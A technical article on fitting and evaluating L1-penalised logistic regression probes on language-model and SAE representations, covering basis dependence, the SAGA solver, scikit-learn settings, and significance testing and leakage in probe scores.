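The rule only covers the first coordinate to enter. Once that coordinate has a weight, the residuals change, and another coordinate enters only if it helps explain what is left. A near-copy of the first coordinate may therefore never enter, however large its own class-mean difference. In probing, predictors are commonly highly correlated, and they often greatly outnumber the observations. Zou warns in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* that the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, can give unsatisfactory results in either case.

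In *Logistic Regression with l1 Regularization*, Narasimhan fits the model at 100 penalty strengths to simulated data with 50 examples and 50 coordinates, only three of which affect the label. A few weights stay non-zero under much stronger penalties than the others. At the strength with the lowest test error, the estimates for the three relevant coordinates are fairly accurate, but a few irrelevant coordinates also have non-zero weights.

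### Scale and basis

If a coordinate is multiplied by ten, an unpenalised probe just gives it a tenth of the weight. Under an L1 penalty, the smaller weight also incurs a tenth of the penalty, so the probe is penalised less for using the coordinate. The coordinate's class-mean difference is also ten times as large, and its weight becomes nonzero at a tenth of the previous C.

Researchers often deal with this by standardising each coordinate, rescaling it to a mean of zero and a variance of one. With balanced classes, the class means of a standardised coordinate can differ by at most 2, and they differ by that much only if the coordinate takes one value for all positive inputs and another for all negative ones. The entry rule then implies that the probe is empty for any such dataset when C is 2/n or less, which is 0.01 or less with 200 training examples.

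Standardising also changes which coordinates the penalty favours. Suppose two SAE latents each have a value of 5 when active and 0 otherwise. One is active on 4% of positive inputs and no negative ones. The other is active on 52% of positive inputs and 48% of negative ones. Both have a class-mean difference of 0.2, and each gives 52% accuracy alone. After standardising, the differences are 0.29 for the rare latent and 0.08 for the common one, so the rare latent would enter the model first. This could be an advantage if the researcher wants latents that are reliable when active, but standardising isn't obviously the right choice in every case.

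The choice of basis matters even more. If the best weight vector in two dimensions is (1, 0), its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute weights, is 1. If the space is rotated by 45 degrees, the same classifier has weights of about (0.71, 0.71) and an L1 norm of 1.41. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a weight vector of length one has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along a single coordinate, 64 if it is spread evenly over all of them, and about 51 if its direction is random. The L1 penalty therefore strongly favours directions close to the coordinate axes.

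Rotating the representations doesn't change the predictions of L2-penalised logistic regression, as Ng proves. Let M be a rotation matrix. Replacing every representation x with Mx and the weights w with Mw leaves every score unchanged, because (Mw)·(Mx) = w·x. It also leaves the L2 penalty unchanged, because a rotation preserves the length of w. So if w was the best weight vector before the rotation, Mw is the best one afterwards, and every prediction is the same. Ng lists unpenalised logistic regression and the perceptron among the other methods with this property. L1-penalised logistic regression and decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time don't have it.

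This invariance holds for unstandardised data. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance stretches the space along whichever axes are in use, so rotating and then standardising can give a different L2 probe from standardising alone.

### How many examples each penalty needs

This dependence on the basis can be worth accepting because, when the basis is a good one, the L1 penalty can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose that some probe with only r non-zero weights, none of them very large, has a low expected loss. Ng proves that L1-penalised logistic regression, with its penalty chosen on held-out data, can come close to that loss using a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of coordinates, and at most polynomially with r, the size of the weights and the precision required.

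A rough calculation from the entry rule shows where the logarithm comes from. In a balanced sample of n examples, an irrelevant coordinate with unit variance will typically have a class-mean difference of around 2/√n by chance. The largest of d such differences is roughly √(2 ln d) times that. A relevant coordinate with a difference of δ exceeds this largest chance difference once n is above about 8 ln(d)/δ². If δ is 1, that means about 55 examples for a thousand coordinates and 110 for a million.

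Rotation-invariant methods, including L2-penalised logistic regression, have no such guarantee. Ng shows that for any such method there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds a cut-off, but the number of examples required grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates. The proof starts from a known result that some linear classification problem in d dimensions needs this many examples. Rotating that problem can put the relevant direction along the first coordinate, so that the label depends only on that coordinate. A rotation-invariant method makes the same predictions after the rotation as before, so it needs just as many examples.

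Ng also compared the two penalties on simulated data with up to 1,000 coordinates. He used 100 training examples and held out 30% of them to choose the penalty strength. The label's probability depended on one coordinate in the first simulation, on three in the second, and on all of them in the third, where each coordinate had half the weight of the one before. With one relevant coordinate, the L1 model's error stayed very low up to 1,000 coordinates, while the L2 model's error quickly approached 50%. The L1 model was also clearly better in the other two simulations when there were many coordinates.

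All of these simulations suit the L1 penalty, because most of the signal is in a few coordinates of the given basis. The theorem about rotation-invariant methods is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that L2 needs a lot of data on every problem. Ng notes that support vector machines, which are also rotation-invariant, are known to work well in very high dimensions when the gap between the classes is large relative to the spread of the data.

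### A signal spread over many coordinates

Suppose a representation has 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class, and its mean differs by 0.2 between the classes. The best classifier that uses only one coordinate would be right 54% of the time, while the best classifier that uses all 1,000 would be right 99.9% of the time.

A researcher has 100 examples of each class and fits an L1-penalised probe with C = 0.02. The entry threshold is 4/(200 × 0.02) = 1. Sampling noise shifts each measured difference by about 0.14, so the largest is likely to be around 0.66. No coordinate reaches the threshold, so every weight is zero and the probe's accuracy is 50%.

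The researcher could instead use the class-mean differences measured on the same 200 examples as weights, and put the cut-off halfway between the two classes' average scores. This difference-of-means probe is about 99.5% accurate. The two averages are about 40 apart and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of about 7.7, so the cut-off is 2.6 standard deviations from either average. An L2-penalised probe does equally well if its penalty is strong enough, because as C approaches zero, the condition wⱼ = C gⱼ becomes wⱼ = C(n/4)δⱼ, which is the difference-of-means direction multiplied by a small constant.

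Suppose the researcher now rotates the space so that the first coordinate is the sum of the original coordinates divided by √1000. Its class-mean difference is 0.2 × √1000, or about 6.3, and the true difference of every other coordinate is zero. If the researcher standardises the new coordinates, the first has a difference of about 1.9, which is above the threshold of 1, so the L1 probe gives it a non-zero weight. The other coordinates differ only by noise and get zero weight. The L1 probe's accuracy is now about 99.9%, higher than that of the difference-of-means probe, which still has 999 noisy weights.

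The L1 probe's advantage is larger when the signal is weaker. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in one coordinate and are equal in the other 999. The L1 probe uses only the relevant coordinate and is right about 84% of the time, which is the best any classifier can do. Noise in the other weights reduces the difference-of-means probe's accuracy to about 66%.

| Where the signal is | L1 probe, C = 0.02 | Difference of means |
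|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 in each of 1,000 coordinates | 50% | 99.5% |
| The same signal rotated into one coordinate | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| A difference of 2 in one coordinate, none in 999 | 84% | 66% |

C = 0.02 is a strong penalty, and the first coordinate would enter the unrotated probe at a C of about 0.03. But a better C can't fully solve the problem, because an L1 solution generally has no more non-zero weights than there are training examples. The best possible accuracy is 66% with 16 of these coordinates, 87% with 128 and 92% with 200, so no L1 probe fitted to 200 examples could match the difference-of-means probe.

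An L1-penalised probe tests whether an attribute is decodable from a few coordinates of the given basis. If the probe scores poorly, fitting a dense probe to the same data is an easy way to check whether the basis is the reason. If the dense probe does well, the attribute is linearly decodable but spread over many coordinates.

### Sparse probes on SAE latents

If an SAE gives each concept its own latent, it does for real representations what the rotation did in the example. Ng's result then suggests that L1 probes on the latents should beat L2 probes on the raw activations, especially when training data is scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues started with the similar hypothesis that latents that match concepts would be most useful in difficult conditions, where a probe benefits more from a helpful bias.

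Their 113 binary classification datasets covered tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and logically valid inferences. They probed the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using up to 1,024 training examples, and scored each probe by its AUC. The raw-activation baselines were L2-penalised logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They tried ten settings for each method.

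Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks the method with the best validation AUC and then reports its test AUC, so that test scores did not affect the choice of method. They compared a researcher who had only the baselines with one who could also choose an SAE probe. Choosing by validation AUC works only if the validation data resemble the test data, so under label noise and distribution shift they compared L2-penalised logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

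| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain from SAE probes at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Distribution shift | Test inputs in another language or otherwise altered, for 8 datasets | SAE probes often did worse than the baseline |

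The simulated researcher chose SAE probes for some datasets, up to 40 depending on the conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

One can trace the failure under distribution shift to a specific latent. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the shifted test set translated the prompts into French. A single SAE latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the English test set and 0.64 on the French one. It was active on the English phrase but not on its French translation. The latent represented the English phrase rather than the concept, and a sparse probe that relies on such a latent has few other latents to use when it fails.

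They also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in AUC under the shift. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the less relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop, so it came mainly from the relevant latents themselves generalising poorly.

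One result favoured sparsity. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the vote. A single-latent probe, a 128-latent probe and logistic regression on the raw activations were about equally accurate overall, but on the sentences where the vote disagreed with the label, the single-latent probe did best and the raw-activation probe did worst. The single-latent probe presumably had less capacity to learn the labelling errors.

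Across all the datasets, SAE probes did better with 128 latents than with 16. We would expect this if the relevant information were spread over many latents, as in the 1,000-coordinate example, but the result doesn't prove that it was, since an SAE also loses some of the information in the original representation. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the L1 penalty, because the SAE probes and the logistic regression baseline differed in their coordinates, their penalties and whether the researchers had selected coordinates beforehand. An L1 probe on raw activations and an L2 probe on the same latents would have helped to separate these effects.

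### Why another comparison favoured SAE probes

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text (max-pooling) and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest differences in mean between the classes. L1-penalised logistic regression on these latents generally did better than L2-penalised logistic regression on the raw activations at the last token.

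Max-pooling explains a good part of the disagreement. If a passage contains a threat in its second sentence but ends with something harmless, the last token's representation may carry only a weak trace of the threat, while max-pooling retains the latent's response to it. Kantamneni and colleagues also saw this effect. On a random subset of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time at the last token and 19.6% of the time with max-pooling.

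That comparison gives the SAE probe every token but the baseline only one. Max-pooling the raw activations doesn't make it fair, since both teams found that this works poorly, probably because a raw coordinate's highest value has no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead gave the baseline a learned weighting of the tokens, similar to attention in a transformer, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Tillman and Mossing didn't include such a baseline, so the advantage they found for SAE probes may come more from pooling than from the latents.

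Sentiment was the exception in Tillman and Mossing's results, and it supports this explanation. With little training data, max-pooled SAE probes did worse on film reviews than last-token probes. They suggest that most of the sentiment signal is already at the last token and that pooling mainly adds noise. Using the SAE at the last token alone improved the result.

The studies also differed in the model, the number of datasets and the number of latents per probe. But Tillman and Mossing found that performance wasn't very sensitive to the number of latents. With plenty of training data, ten latents were enough for a competitive harassment probe, so information about harassment, at least, seems to be concentrated in a few latents of their SAE. However, in two of four tests under distribution shift, SAE probes generalised worse than last-token probes with similar scores on in-distribution data.

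They found that switching between L1 and L2 made no noticeable difference to performance, though they give no figures. This isn't surprising, because keeping only 1,000 of 512,000 latents had already removed more than 99% of the coordinates, which is most of what an L1 penalty could have done. Their preferred penalty was also weak. With C = 0.1 and about 8,000 training examples for the factual questions, the entry threshold would be 0.005, compared with 1 in the worked example. A penalty that weak could leave many of the 1,000 latents in the probe.

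### A test with known directions

Nobody knows which directions an ideal SAE would find in a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses artificial representations built from known directions. Each representation has 768 coordinates and is the sum of a constant vector and a few active features out of 16,384. Every feature has its own direction, so the features are linear by construction. Some features tend to occur together, and some can only occur when a more general feature does.

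The best of several types of SAE, each trained with 4,096 latents, averaged an F1 of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect the feature it matched best. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that are detected. L2-penalised logistic regression on the raw coordinates averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

The comparison somewhat favours the logistic regression probes, which were trained on labels and had a separately tuned cut-off for each feature, while a latent counted as detecting its feature whenever it was above zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested latents one at a time, so an L1 probe that combined several might have done better. Still, the comparison shows that training an SAE doesn't guarantee a basis in which each feature has its own coordinate, even when every feature is a direction.

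The raw coordinates would be a poor basis for an L1 probe too. The feature directions are close to random, so a typical one is spread over all 768 coordinates, and its L1 penalty is about 22 times that of a vector of the same length along a single axis. The L2 penalty is the same for both.

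## How does SAGA fit the probe, and which settings matter?

The L1 penalty sets weights exactly to zero because the absolute value has a corner there, but the corner also makes the probe harder to fit. Gradient descent, the standard fitting method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step down the slope of the objective. The slope of |w| is 1 when w is positive, −1 when w is negative, and undefined at zero. Suppose a weight should be zero but is currently 0.03, and the loss is flat nearby. With a step size of 0.05 and a penalty of 1 per unit of weight, gradient descent moves it to −0.02, then back to 0.03, and keeps alternating between the two. Smaller steps bring the weight closer to zero, but it almost never lands there. The researcher would end up with thousands of tiny weights and no good way to tell which should be zero.

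The solution is to take the gradient step on the loss alone and then apply the penalty exactly, by soft-thresholding. For a threshold t, this replaces a weight v with

- v − t if v is above t
- v + t if v is below −t
- 0 otherwise

The result is the number u that minimises t|u| + ½(u − v)², so it balances staying close to v against the penalty. In the example, t is 0.05, so the weight goes from 0.03 to exactly zero and stays there.

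### One SAGA update

An exact gradient step needs a prediction for every training example. Stochastic gradient descent saves time by using one random example per step, but the gradient of a single example is noisy. The noise doesn't disappear near the minimum, so the steps have to keep shrinking. *SAGA* (Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2014) proposed an algorithm that stores the last gradient computed for each example and uses these to cancel most of the noise.

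For logistic regression, the gradient of one example's loss is (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. The representation xᵢ never changes, so SAGA needs to store only the error pᵢ − yᵢ for each example. In Di Palma and colleagues' experiment, which used 8,530 film reviews, each with 4,096 coordinates, SAGA needs to store 8,530 numbers instead of about 35 million.

Dividing the probe's objective by nC gives the average loss plus λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, where λ = 1/(nC). Write sᵢ for the stored errors, G for the average of sᵢxᵢ over all examples, and γ for the step size. One update works as follows:

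1. Pick an example i at random and compute its error e = pᵢ − yᵢ with the current weights.
2. Compute the direction D = (e − sᵢ)xᵢ + G.
3. Move the weights to w − γD.
4. Soft-threshold each weight by γλ.
5. Replace sᵢ with e, and update G.

The intercept goes through the same steps except for the soft-thresholding.

In a small example, four reviews have two coordinates each, and the probe has no intercept. The positive reviews are at (2, 1) and (1, −1), and the negative ones are at (−1, 1) and (−2, 0). C is 1.25, so λ is 0.2. The step size is also 0.2, which makes the threshold 0.04. All weights start at zero, so the stored errors are −0.5 for the positive reviews and 0.5 for the negative ones, and G is (−0.75, 0.125). Whichever review comes first, its error matches the stored one, so D equals G. The weights move to (0.15, −0.025), and soft-thresholding turns them into (0.11, 0).

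Suppose the next example is (2, 1):

- Its score is 0.22 and its probability is 0.555, so its error is now −0.445 instead of −0.5.
- The change of 0.055, multiplied by the representation, is (0.110, 0.055). Adding G gives D = (−0.640, 0.180).
- The step takes the weights to (0.238, −0.036).
- Soft-thresholding gives (0.198, 0).

The second weight moved away from zero and the threshold put it back. If SAGA continues, the weights approach (1.20, 0).

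Averaged over all the examples SAGA could pick, (e − sᵢ)xᵢ is the exact gradient minus G, so D averages to the exact gradient. As the weights settle, each new error gets closer to the stored one and the noise fades, so SAGA can use the same step size throughout. An older method, SAG, divides the correction by n, which reduces the noise further but makes the direction wrong on average. Defazio's thesis, *New Optimisation Methods for Machine Learning* (2015), notes that SAG had no theoretical support for objectives with an added penalty of this kind. In tests on four datasets, Defazio and colleagues found little difference in speed between SAGA and most of its rivals, and advise choosing between the methods based on their properties.

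### Step size and convergence

The safe step size depends on L, an upper bound on how fast the gradient of any one example's loss can change. For logistic regression, L is a quarter of the squared length of the longest training representation, counting the intercept as an extra coordinate equal to 1. The guarantees also depend on whether the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some amount μ > 0 in every direction.

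| Loss | Step size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, μ known | 1/(2(μn + L)) | A bound on the expected squared distance from the best weights shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/(2(μn + L)) per update |
| Strongly convex, μ unknown | 1/(3L) | The same kind of bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − min(1/(4n), μ/(3L)) per update |
| Convex only | 1/(3L) | After k updates, the expected objective at the average of all the weight vectors so far exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times n/k |

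An L1 probe usually falls in the last row. If there are more coordinates than examples, the weights can change in some directions without changing any prediction, so the loss is flat in those directions. In the last row, halving the bound takes twice as many passes through the data, whereas in the second row the bound on the squared distance can shrink by up to 22% in every pass.

None of the rows quite matches what scikit-learn does. With a pure L1 penalty, the step size in scikit-learn's *_sag.py* is 1/(2L), which is 50% larger than the theorem for convex losses requires. Setting μ to zero in the first row gives the same step size, but that row then guarantees nothing, because its bound no longer shrinks from one step to the next. scikit-learn also returns the last weights instead of the average. This suits a sparse probe, since an averaged weight is rarely exactly zero unless it was zero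 at every step. SAGA usually converges anyway, but researchers should check that it has.

### Choosing a solver

Only two of scikit-learn's solvers for logistic regression accept an L1 penalty.

| | saga | liblinear |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | Any, in one multinomial model | Two, or one probe per class with a wrapper |
| Intercept | Not penalised | Penalised |
| L1 and L2 together | Yes | No |
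| Recommended for | Large datasets | Small datasets |

A multinomial model fits the weight vectors for all classes together. In scikit-learn's *Multiclass sparse logistic regression on 20newsgroups*, which sorts messages by topic, it was more accurate than separate probes for each class and trained faster. It uses more memory, because SAGA has to store one number per class for each example.

Unlike SAGA, liblinear penalises the intercept. If 20 of 200 training examples are positive, liblinear's intercept stays at zero for any C below 0.0125, and a probe with no other non-zero weights then gives every input a probability of one half. SAGA would give the correct 10%. A coordinate with a large and nearly constant value can also replace the intercept with a smaller penalty, so liblinear may give it a non-zero weight even if it contains no information about the attribute. Raising liblinear's intercept_scaling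 setting reduces both problems.

scikit-learn's *plot sparse logistic regression mnist* describes SAGA as fast when examples greatly outnumber coordinates. Probing datasets are often the other way round, and for a binary attribute with a few hundred examples, liblinear may well be quicker.

### Current code

Most published code asks for the L1 penalty with penalty="l1". According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.8* (2025), that setting is now deprecated and will disappear in version 1.10, and l1_ratio=1 replaces it. The following code fits a probe and chooses C by cross-validation:

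```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import GridSearchCV
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

pipeline = make_pipeline(
    StandardScaler(),
    LogisticRegression(solver="saga", l1_ratio=1, tol=1e-4,
                       max_iter=5000, random_state=0),
)
search = GridSearchCV(
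    pipeline,
    {"logisticregression__C": np.logspace(-4, 1, 11)},
    scoring="neg_log_loss",
)
search.fit(X_train, y_train)
probe = search.best_estimator_
```

Because the scaler is inside the pipeline, each round of cross-validation computes the means and variances from its training data only. Scaling the whole dataset first would leak information about the held-out examples into the fit.

Deleting `penalty="l1"` from old code without adding `l1_ratio=1` produces an L2 probe without an error message, because `l1_ratio` defaults to 0 and SAGA accepts either penalty. Running the new code on a scikit-learn version before 1.8 also produces an L2 probe, because `l1_ratio` then applied only to a mixture of the two penalties. Counting the zeros in the fitted weights is a quick way to catch both mistakes.

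### How the settings can change the result

**Scaling.** The longest representation determines the step size for every coordinate. If one coordinate has values around 1,000 and the others have values around 1, L is about 250,000 and the step size is about 0.000002. With 1,000 examples, scikit-learn's default limit of 100 passes allows 100,000 updates. The weight of an ordinary coordinate with a class-mean difference of 1 could then reach only about 0.05. If all 4,096 coordinates have unit variance, the step size is around 0.0005 and the same number of updates could take the weight to about 12, which is more than enough. scikit-learn guarantees fast convergence only if the coordinates have roughly the same scale.

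Subtracting the mean from SAE latents turns their many zeros into non-zero numbers, so the solver can no longer save time by skipping them. Standardising also inflates rare latents. If a latent is active on just one of 8,000 training examples, its standardised value there is about 89, which adds about 8,000 to that example's squared length and affects the step size as much as thousands of ordinary coordinates do. Dropping latents that are active on only a few examples avoids this inflation, as does dividing each latent by its largest value instead of standardising.

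**Iterations and tolerance.** SAGA starts with all weights at zero, so if it stops too early, the useful weights may still be far too small. After each pass, scikit-learn's *_sag_fast.pyx.tp* divides the largest change in any weight by the largest weight, and stops if the result is no greater than the tolerance. The result can therefore be small because the weights are moving slowly, even if they are still far from the solution. If each pass covers only 1% of the remaining distance, a tolerance of 0.001 stops the solver while a weight is still off by about 10% of the largest weight. The user gets no warning, because scikit-learn warns only when the solver reaches the maximum number of passes. Scikit-learn also counts a probe as converged if its weights are all zero and didn't change during the last pass, so a penalty that is too strong gives a score at chance and no warning.

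**Random seed.** The seed determines the order in which SAGA visits the examples. The objective is convex, so all fully converged runs reach the same minimum value. If the accuracy or the list of non-zero weights depends on the seed, either the fit has not converged or several sets of weights are equally good. Several sets can be equally good if two coordinates are exact copies, because the probe can then divide the weight between them in any proportion.

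**Class weights.** With class_weight="balanced", scikit-learn weights each example by n divided by twice the size of its class. If 10% of the examples are positive, the positive ones get a weight of 5 and the negative ones about 0.56. Without these weights, a weak probe may predict the negative class for every example, even if the same coordinates could produce a balanced accuracy well above 50% with them. The weights also make the predicted probabilities of the rarer class too high for the original population, so the resulting loss isn't comparable with that of an unweighted probe. Scikit-learn computes the step size from the representations alone, but a weight of 5 multiplies an example's gradient by five, so in theory the step may be much too large.

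**Penalty strength**, set by C, can have the largest effect of any setting. In the example of the 1,000 weak coordinates, an L1 probe with a strong penalty scored 50% on data that a dense probe classified almost perfectly.

### Checking that the fit has converged

The optimality conditions from the previous section provide a direct test. For each coordinate, C gⱼ should be 1 if the weight is positive, −1 if it is negative, and between the two if it is zero. With labels coded as 0 and 1 and no class weights, this code checks them:

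```python
Z = probe[:-1].transform(X_train)
model = probe[-1]
w = model.coef_[0]
p = model.predict_proba(Z)[:, 1]
Cg = model.C * (Z.T @ (y_train - p))

print(model.n_iter_)
print(np.abs(Cg - np.sign(w))[w != 0].max(initial=0))  # should be near 0
print(np.abs(Cg[w == 0]).max(initial=0))               # should be at most about 1
```

In the example with four reviews, the weights after the second update are (0.198, 0). C gⱼ is 3.14 for the first coordinate, where it should be 1, and −0.62 for the second, which is within the allowed range. The right set of weights is already non-zero, but the first weight is only a sixth of its final size. All four predictions are already correct, so the accuracy wouldn't have shown that this weight was still too small.

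Another check is to fit the same data with liblinear, using a large intercept_scaling, and compute the objective for both sets of weights. If liblinear's value is clearly lower, SAGA has not converged to the minimum. A simpler check is to refit the probe with a tenth of the tolerance and a higher maximum number of passes. If the score stays the same but the list of non-zero weights changes, the first fit was good enough for reporting a score but not for interpreting the weights.

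Convergence matters even more when plotting the weights over a range of C values. scikit-learn's *plot_logistic_path.py* uses a low tolerance for this reason. It also goes from the strongest penalty to the weakest and sets warm_start=True, which is meant to start each fit from the previous solution. Warm starts work with SAGA, but according to scikit-learn's documentation they have no effect with liblinear, the solver this script uses.

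### Choosing C by validation

The usual approach is to fit the probe with a range of C values, each a few times larger than the last, and keep the one with the best validation score. If the best value is at either end of the range, the range was too narrow.

Accuracy is a poor score for choosing C. In the earlier example, the probe had one coordinate that agreed with the label 80% of the time. With 200 examples, its accuracy is 80% for every C above about 0.017, so accuracy can't distinguish between these values. Its cross-entropy loss does vary, falling from 0.64 at C = 0.02 towards 0.50 as the penalty weakens. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) announces that LogisticRegressionCV, a class that chooses C automatically, will switch its default score from accuracy to cross-entropy loss in version 1.11.

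The C that predicts best often gives nonzero weights to some irrelevant coordinates, as it did in Narasimhan's simulation. Researchers who mainly want a short list of coordinates can choose the smallest C whose score is within one standard error of the best, though this can reduce accuracy. In scikit-learn's example with handwritten digits, a sparse L1 model is over 80% accurate, but an L2 model does significantly better.

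Because the loss term is a sum over examples, the effect of a given C changes slightly even within cross-validation. In the five-fold version, each fit uses 80% of the training data but the final probe uses all of it, so with the same C, the penalty per example is 20% weaker in the final probe.

### Different penalties for different models

Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, used L1-penalised probes to compare several types of image generator. They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. For each attribute, they trained a probe on each of four models' representations, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and tested it on 200 other examples. The probes were lasso regressions rather than logistic ones, but the penalty works the same way.

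The penalty strength varied by a factor of 20. A lasso fitted to balanced labels of 0 and 1 gives the first coordinate a nonzero weight when the difference between that coordinate's class means exceeds four times the penalty.

| Model | Coordinates | Penalty | Class-mean difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 512 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Vector-quantised VAE (VQVAE) | 768 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
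| Diffusion model | 12,288 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Normalizing flow | 12,288 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Badrinath and colleagues concluded that attributes were most linearly separable in the normalizing flow and the VQVAE, and that probes on the diffusion model did poorly. They plausibly attribute the poor result to the diffusion model's "representation" being a heavily noised version of the image, but its probes also had a penalty four times as strong as the VAE's. With a single penalty per model, we can't tell how much each factor contributed. This doesn't obviously undermine the result for the normalizing flow, whose probes did well despite the strongest penalty.

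Giving every model the same penalty wouldn't have been fair either, because its effect depends on the scale of the coordinates. A stronger penalty is also reasonable for models with 12,288 coordinates, since each probe had at most 7,200 training examples and so had much more room to overfit. However, that doesn't explain why the diffusion model and the normalizing flow, which have the same number of coordinates, needed such different penalties. Badrinath and colleagues don't describe how they chose the penalties.

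A fairer comparison would standardise each model's coordinates, search the same wide range of penalties, and choose a penalty for each model with the same validation data, instead of using one penalty for all of them. Plotting accuracy against the number of non-zero weights would also help, because if one model's curve is above another's everywhere, the ranking doesn't depend on the penalty.

### A recent recipe

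Tillman and Mossing give their settings in enough detail to copy. They chose C and the number of latents together.

| | SAE latents | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | saga | lbfgs |
| Penalty | L1 | L2 |
| Tolerance | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Coordinates kept | 1,000 | All |

These are sensible starting values, but C = 0.1 suits their dataset size and latent scale. With 8,000 training examples, nC is 800. A researcher with 200 examples would need C = 4 to keep the same penalty relative to the average loss, and might still prefer a smaller C, which penalises more strongly, because small samples are noisier. The tolerance of 0.001 is ten times looser than scikit-learn's default, which is probably fine for monitoring, where only the score matters. Someone who wants to interpret the weights should use a stricter tolerance and check the optimality conditions.

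## What score shows that an attribute is decodable?

On a balanced dataset, an attribute is linearly decodable if a probe's true accuracy on new inputs is above 50%. But researchers can only measure accuracy on a sample, and a measured 57% may be due to chance. A high score may also come from test inputs that are too similar to the training inputs. Even a true accuracy of 90% isn't evidence of anything the network computed if a classifier that only counts the words in the input also scores 90%.

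### Sampling error

If a probe has accuracy a, its measured score on n test inputs has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a probe that guesses on 200 balanced inputs, a is 0.5 and the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so about one such probe in 20 scores 56% or more. The film-review probe of Di Palma and colleagues scored 91.8% on 1,066 sentences, which gives a standard error of 0.8 points, so sampling error can't explain its 42-point lead over guessing.

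Two probes tested on the same inputs tend to make the same mistakes, so a small difference between their scores, such as one between neighbouring layers, should be judged by the inputs on which they disagree. Suppose the probe on layer 14 is right and the probe on layer 13 wrong on 40 of the 1,066 sentences, and the reverse happens on 26. Layer 14 leads by 14 sentences, or 1.3 percentage points. If the two layers were equally good, the lead would have a standard error of √66, or about 8 sentences, so this is only weak evidence that layer 14 is better.

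### Trying many layers

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and a researcher may well probe all of them and report the best score. Suppose no layer carries the attribute and the 32 scores are independent. With 200 test inputs, the expected best score is about 57%, and there is roughly an 80% chance that at least one layer reaches 56%.

| Test inputs | Standard error at chance | Expected best of 32 useless probes |
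|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 65% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 51% |

Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so real scores are correlated and the best score is usually a bit lower than this. The simplest solution is to choose the layer using validation data.

When there is too little data for a separate validation set, a permutation test can correct for the search:

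1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels, including the choice of layer and penalty, and record the final score.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled runs that scored at least as high as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.

If the real score is the best of 32 layers, each shuffled score is also the best of 32, so the p-value accounts for the search and for the correlation between layers. This can require a very large number of fits. If the researcher has fixed the probe without using the test set, shuffling the test labels and rescoring the same predictions is enough and takes seconds.

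A probe can have a small p-value and still predict poorly. With 100,000 independent test inputs, an accuracy of 50.5% is more than three standard errors above chance, so the attribute is almost certainly decodable, but only barely.

### Leakage between splits

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) describe how leakage nearly misled them. To study whether language models represent the spelling of words, they trained several probes, including one that predicted a word's most frequent letter. In an early version, they used only about 100 words and split the examples at random, so the same words could appear in both the training and test sets. A probe on Qwen3-8B scored 100% with this split but 35.8% when they held out whole words. Always guessing the most common answer scored 30.9%.

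The low score was also misleading, because each probe had only about 26 words to learn from. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words, and whole words still held out for testing, accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 25.6% for always guessing the most common answer. The experiments also differed in the number of examples and the layers probed, so we can't attribute the whole change to the vocabulary.

An ordinary permutation test would have missed the leak. It shuffles the labels example by example, so two copies of the same word can get different labels, and memorising words no longer helps. Probes trained on the shuffled labels score at chance while the real probe scores 100%, so the p-value is tiny. Detecting the leak requires giving all copies of a word the same random label. If a probe still beats chance on the test set, it must be recognising words.

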